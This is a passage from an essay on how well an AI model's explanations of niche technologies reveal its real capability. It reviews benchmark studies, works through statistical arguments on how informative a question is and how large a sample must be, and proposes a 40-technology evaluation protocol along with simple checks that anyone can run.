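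The most useful result for the informal test is that Sonnet's score did not change when it received the advice. Even a specific and correct description of a method did not enable it to carry the method out. However, Sonnet was given the description, while Opus devised the method itself, and a model that can do that is probably more capable than one that can only repeat it. Producing a good description may therefore still be evidence of capability.

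Written instructions can also help if the model is strong enough to follow them. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) gave two models written procedures for scientific programming problems. The share of main problems solved rose by 6.3 percentage points for the 27-billion-parameter model but did not rise for the 9-billion-parameter model.

### Studies that measure both explaining and using

Neither of the esoteric-language studies graded the models' explanations, so the gap between explaining a language and using it is an inference. That inference is fairly safe for Brainfuck, because the prompt included the language's documentation, which any of these models could presumably have paraphrased. But explaining how to store large numbers in Brainfuck would have required more than describing its eight commands.

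A few studies have measured both explaining and writing code, though mostly on subjects that are not niche. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) gave models letter grades for explaining concepts, repairing faulty syntax and writing code. Functional programming, which builds programs out of mathematical functions, is taught at many universities. Every model did worst at writing code. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got its best grade for explaining and a D or lower for writing code. Three other small models also had a gap of three to four grades between writing code and the other tasks.

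The gap was much narrower for the best models, but someone who has only the explanation may not be able to tell a strong model from a small one that explains well.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared the strategies models described with how they acted in simulated markets where sellers compete over location. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 27% of the time but acted correctly in only one of 135 trials. Judging by its percentages, GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy in 36 trials and acted correctly in 20.

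The study also reports a "gap" for each set of instructions, which seems to be the share of trials in which a model described the right strategy but did not carry it out. If so, GPT-5-mini acted correctly in 8 of the 36 trials where its description was right (22%) and in 12 of the 99 where it was wrong (12%). A correct description then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a 50% probability of correct action to 62%. The numbers are small, so the true ratio could be quite different. On this reading, the model gave an incorrect description in 12 of the 20 trials where it acted correctly, so judging it by its descriptions would miss most of the trials in which it succeeded.

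For quantum computing, the subject of the pizza analogy, separate benchmarks test knowledge and programming. In *Quantum-Audit* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 answered 84% of the knowledge questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 Pro did about as well. Human experts averaged 74.6%, but on a selection of only 30 questions. *QuanBench+* (2026) tests whether models can write quantum programs. In Qiskit, a widely used programming toolkit, GPT-5.1 got 57.1% right on the first attempt and 83.3% when it could use feedback to correct its mistakes. In PennyLane, another toolkit, its score rose from 42.9% to 66.7% with feedback.

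The two benchmarks tested different models with different kinds of question, so the difference between their scores means little. But the improvement after feedback was measured within the same model, and it is large. Anyone who reports a gap between what a model knows and what it can do should therefore say whether the model was allowed to run its code.

Similar gaps can appear in very simple skills. According to *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), two models gave flawless instructions for comparing decimal numbers but did not reliably compare 9.9 with 9.11. A calculator would have solved that problem, much as Python solved Opus's.

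### Abilities that an explanation would miss

An explanation test can also make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 could probably both explain Brainfuck's eight commands clearly. A listener who rated them equally would miss that one solved 79 problems and the other solved four.

Models can also learn to use a technology that they could not have explained beforehand. *CFLBench*, by Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues, tested models on 19 small programming languages invented for the study, so no model could have explained them from memory. The models received a few example programs and could run experiments. GPT-5.2 solved 94.7% of the tasks designed to be solvable from the examples, but only 60.5% of those designed to need experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 matched it on the first kind and solved 42.1% of the second. The languages shared a simple vocabulary that resembled that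 of existing languages, which must have helped.

Historical ciphers are a more striking case, because nobody had published the solutions. AFP (2026), in *'Mixed feelings'*, reported that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October of that year that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. A proposed solution to a long cipher is fairly easy to check, since a wrong key rarely turns pages of symbols into sensible French. Asking the same model to explain how ciphers work would have revealed much less about its capability, because many textbooks already explain this.

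Protein designs have to be checked in a laboratory. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's general-purpose models designed proteins meant to attach to particular target molecules. Laboratory tests found signs of binding for all five targets, and OpenAI put the overall success rate at 11% (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*). That rate can still be useful, because an arbitrary protein would almost never bind to a chosen target and a laboratory can test many designs to find a few that work. Specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result measures what GPT-6.2 could do with those tools. Judging how good 11% is would require the success rate of the specialised models alone on the same five targets.

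## What would a meaningful test look like?

Running a model's programs is a reliable way to mark them, but a capability test needs more than reliable marking, since even a perfect score in Brainfuck would not show how the model would do with DICOM. Benchmark researchers ask test makers to state what they are measuring, draw tasks from the full range their claim covers, and choose a scoring rule. They also want evidence that the scores predict something else. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, say that a benchmark should predict how a model behaves outside it.

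### How the informal test compares with published benchmarks

Bean and colleagues checked how often published benchmarks meet such requirements. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445, which 29 specialists read and coded. The table lists some of their findings alongside the informal test.

| Requirement | Benchmarks in the review | Informal explanation test |
|---|---|---|
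| Say what is being measured | 78.2% define it, though nearly half of these definitions are contested | "Capability", with no definition |
| Measure only that | 21.1% use answer formats that can themselves be hard for a model | Also measures writing style and what the listener already knows |
| Draw tasks from the whole range | 17.1% choose at least some tasks at random | One topic that the tester happened to think of |
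| Compare results statistically | 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | One answer and no estimate of uncertainty |
| Give evidence of validity | 53.4% give some | None |

The informal test fails every row of the table, but Bean and colleagues found a weakness in almost every published benchmark too. Their percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. One advantage of the informal test is that people do ask chatbots to explain things, whereas fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

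Niche technologies that come to mind easily may be unrepresentative test topics. A tester has often heard of them from something written for newcomers, which the model may have read too. Benchmarks have a similar problem. In the review, 12.3% of benchmarks used only tasks that were readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. For example, some reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model could do well on it and still struggle with larger ones.

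### Why an easy question tells you little

Psychologists who design exams have a formula for how much a question reveals. In the two-parameter item response model, the chance *P* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability θ, the question's difficulty *b*, and its discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

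The information in the answer, meaning how much it helps to pin down the model's ability, is:

information = *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*)

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of passing. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) notes that information adds up over independent questions. You can therefore work out how many easy questions give as much information as one well-chosen question, if they all separate stronger from weaker models equally sharply.

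| Chance of passing | *P* × (1 − *P*) | Questions needed to match one with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 13 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 |

A question that 98% of comparable models pass therefore provides about one-thirteenth as much information as one that half of them pass. A failure would be informative, but only about one in 50 models fails. Lay scoring reduces the information further by lowering *a*, since a listener's approval depends only weakly on whether the model knows the subject. Because the formula squares *a*, halving it cuts the information to a quarter.

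The informal test used to be harder. In early 2023, Peskoff and Stewart's experts gave good marks for accuracy to little more than half of the chatbots' answers, so an accurate explanation of an obscure subject distinguished a good model from a poor one. In 2025, Zhao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 140 subjects, such as the Hendra virus, for *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. An automated checker found 98.1% of the facts correct in 100-word descriptions and 96.9% in 500-word ones. The two studies used different questions and measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Very small models still fail on obscure subjects, so the test has become less useful mainly for the models that people most want to compare.

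Many formal benchmarks also no longer separate the leading models reliably. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the top five models' scores on 60 benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated, meaning the scores were too close together to tell the models apart reliably. That count depends on a cautious estimate of the noise, which treats a benchmark of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no more resistant to saturation than those with fixed answers, so asking for an explanation instead of a multiple-choice answer doesn't solve the problem by itself. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. If every leading model explains DICOM well, people can learn about DICOM from any of them, but the explanations don't help them choose a model.

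Testers can choose harder questions for stronger models. Hofmann and colleagues did this automatically for models at different stages of training. On MMLU, their method gave more valid and less noisy results than random selection, with one-fiftieth as many questions.

### Why one topic is a small sample

A long explanation may contain 20 claims that someone could check, which sounds like 20 questions. But claims about the same technology tend to be right or wrong together, because a model that has learned a lot about DICOM will get most of them right and one that has learned little will get many wrong. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. For *k* topics with *m* claims each, and a correlation of ρ between claims on the same topic, the effective sample size is:

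effective sample = *k* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

The table assumes a correlation of 0.3 and a model that gets 90% of claims right. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true accuracy.

| Design | Claims checked | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 topic, 20 claims | 20 | 3 | 17 points |
| 1 topic, 200 claims | 200 | 3.3 | 17 points |
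| 40 topics, 5 claims each | 200 | 91 | 3 points |
| 200 topics, 1 claim each | 200 | 200 | 2 points |

A answer on one topic, however long, gives an effective sample of at most 1/ρ, or about 3.3 independent claims, where ρ is the correlation between its claims. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest about 1,000 questions, but they assume the questions are independent, so 1,000 claims from a few long explanations would not be enough.

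The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but measurements on other kinds of question suggest it is reasonable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed benchmarks whose questions come in groups. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large as it would be if calculated as though the questions were independent. If the groups were equal in size, that implies a correlation of about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in several languages, and 0.1 for RACE-H, another reading benchmark.

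Zhao and colleagues found that one wrong fact in a GPT-4o biography made the next slightly more likely to be wrong, but had no clear effect on later ones. However, their method compares each fact with the average for the same biography, so it leaves out the differences between well-known and little-known people, which are the main reason to expect a correlation here. Even if the correlation were only 0.1, 20 claims about one topic would be worth about seven independent ones, with a standard error of 11 points.

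All this matters only if the tester wants to generalise. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American government's standards agency, NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Checking twenty claims about DICOM can give a good idea of how well the model explains DICOM, but it provides little evidence of how well the model explains niche technologies in general.

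### A protocol for 40 technologies

A test could check whether a model can explain niche technologies that have a public specification, work out how they behave, and use them for small tasks. A workable version might have six steps.

| Step | Faulty inference it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the topics by a fixed rule | It explained the topic I thought of, so it can explain others | Some topics will have few available specialists |
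| Include technologies newer than the training data, and invented ones | Few people understand this, so the model must have worked it out | New topics for each generation of models |
| Have specialists grade blind, with other people's explanations mixed in | It is clear, so it is correct and better than a web search | About $42,000 on the assumptions below |
| Ask about changed cases | It states the rules, so it can apply them | Writing and checking an answer key |
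| Set a job with a checkable result | It can explain the technology, so it can use it | Building a checker for each technology |
| Report errors and abstentions separately | It sounds sure, so it knows | Very little |

To choose the topics, the tester could list the file formats and communication standards published by several standards bodies, remove the famous ones, and group the rest by how much has been written about them. Drawing 40 at random, with some from each group, would ensure that the sample includes poorly documented ones. Picking whatever sounds difficult would be a mistake, because when NIST analysed 22 models' answers to GPQA's hardest questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

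About ten of the 40 technologies should be newer than the model's training data, and the tester should give the model their official documentation. The tester should also ask about ten invented technologies and score those answers separately. With only ten, even a model that never treats one as real could have a true failure rate of up to 26%.

For each real technology, a specialist writes an explanation and a rubric of five points that any good explanation must get right. To provide a web-search baseline, a non-expert writes another explanation after half an hour of searching the web with AI summaries turned off. An editor puts these two explanations and the model's into the same format and makes them similar in length. Two other specialists then mark each of the five points in each explanation as right, wrong or missing, without knowing who or what wrote it.

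The specialist's explanation also tests the grading. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, applied automatic measures of hallucination to medical answers from a doctor and from GPT-3.5. The doctor scored considerably worse, although the researchers had treated the doctor's answers as correct. The measures were responding to how doctors talk to patients, for example by mentioning several possible diagnoses. If graders score specialists' explanations below non-experts', the tester should check the rubric before trusting any of the scores.

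Norman and colleagues say that specialists commonly charge several hundred dollars an hour. If each explanation and rubric takes two hours to write, and each grader takes 15 minutes to mark each answer, the 40 topics would take 140 hours and cost $42,000 at $300 an hour. Grading another model on the same topics would cost only about $6,000, because the tester could reuse the rubrics. Recruiting specialists may be harder than paying them, since the design needs three for each technology. They may also tire of the work. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a university team that was building a chatbot to advise teachers. The team's experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and struggled to write grading criteria, and the team eventually combined their judgements with those of developers and a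 language model.

Automatic fact-checking is far cheaper. Zhao and colleagues' system splits an answer into single claims and looks for support for each on Wikipedia, then in Google results if necessary, for about seven cents an answer. It agreed with human checkers on 89% of claims. That is good enough to catch a poor explanation, but with 11% disagreement it can't reliably measure an error rate of 3%. It also counts a claim as wrong if it finds no support, which will happen often when little has been written about the technology.

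Questions about changed cases are quicker to mark. In DICOM, for example, two machines agree on a format before they exchange any images. The tester could ask what happens if a scanner offers only a compressed format that the hospital's archive does not support. The machines can't agree on a format, so the scanner can't send the images. Such questions still seem hard enough to be informative. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models in artificial worlds where the truth is known, leading models rarely misreported what they had directly observed but still made mistakes when they had to predict the consequences of an event. Fresh wording also matters. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy on law and ethics questions fell by 19.8 percentage points when the researchers reworded them.

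For the practical job, the model could write a program that removes the patient's name from a DICOM file. Software can then check that the name is gone and that the image is unchanged. The tester should run the test with and without tools and report both results, since tools seem to have made most of the difference between GPT-5.4's best and worst scores in Brainfuck.

Finally, the tester should count errors and abstentions separately, because models differ a lot in how often they guess. The tester should also count missing points separately, because a model can avoid errors by saying very little.

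### Do the scores predict anything else?

The tester would still have to show that the explanation scores measure capability. One way is to run a dozen models through the whole protocol and check whether those that explain best also do best on the practical tasks.

That is a stronger check than comparing two sets of graded explanations. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing an answer and scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept label. Two sets of graded explanations might therefore agree because both reward the same style of writing.

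Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks of knowledge ranked the models in much the same order as benchmarks of reasoning. This favours the informal test, since it suggests that a model that knows more probably reasons better too. But their models ranged from very small to very large, which makes such agreement easier to find. Among models of similar strength the agreement can disappear, as it did for the agents that scored nearly the same in Python but very differently in Brainfuck.

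Forty topics would also be too few to separate models of similar ability. If the models answer the same questions and their results correlate at 0.5, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance. And if the models ranked in the same order on explanations and practical jobs, testers could use only the jobs, which a computer can mark for almost nothing.

### Testing a model without expertise or a budget

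Most people are experts in something, even if it is only their own job or the rules of a local sports league. If they ask a chatbot to explain that subject, they will notice what the chatbot gets wrong or leaves out. Questions about unusual situations at work are an even better test, because introductory articles are unlikely to answer them.

People can also set a task whose result they can check without understanding the method. For example, someone who knows no Brainfuck can ask for a program that reads a word and prints its letters in alphabetical order, paste it into a free online interpreter, and type in "scanner". The output should be "acennrs". Testing several words is better than testing one, and if the program fails, it is fair to show the model the output and let it try again.

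A tester can add a question about an invented technology in a minute. Searching for the real technology is just as quick, and may turn up a page that explains it as well as the chatbot does.

The easiest way to check how much an impressive explanation shows about a model's capability is to ask a much weaker model the same question, such as a small one that runs on a laptop. This gives some idea of how often an incapable model would also please the listener. The comparison works best if a friend hides which model gave which answer. If the listener likes both explanations equally, they need to try a harder question before concluding that the stronger model is capable.
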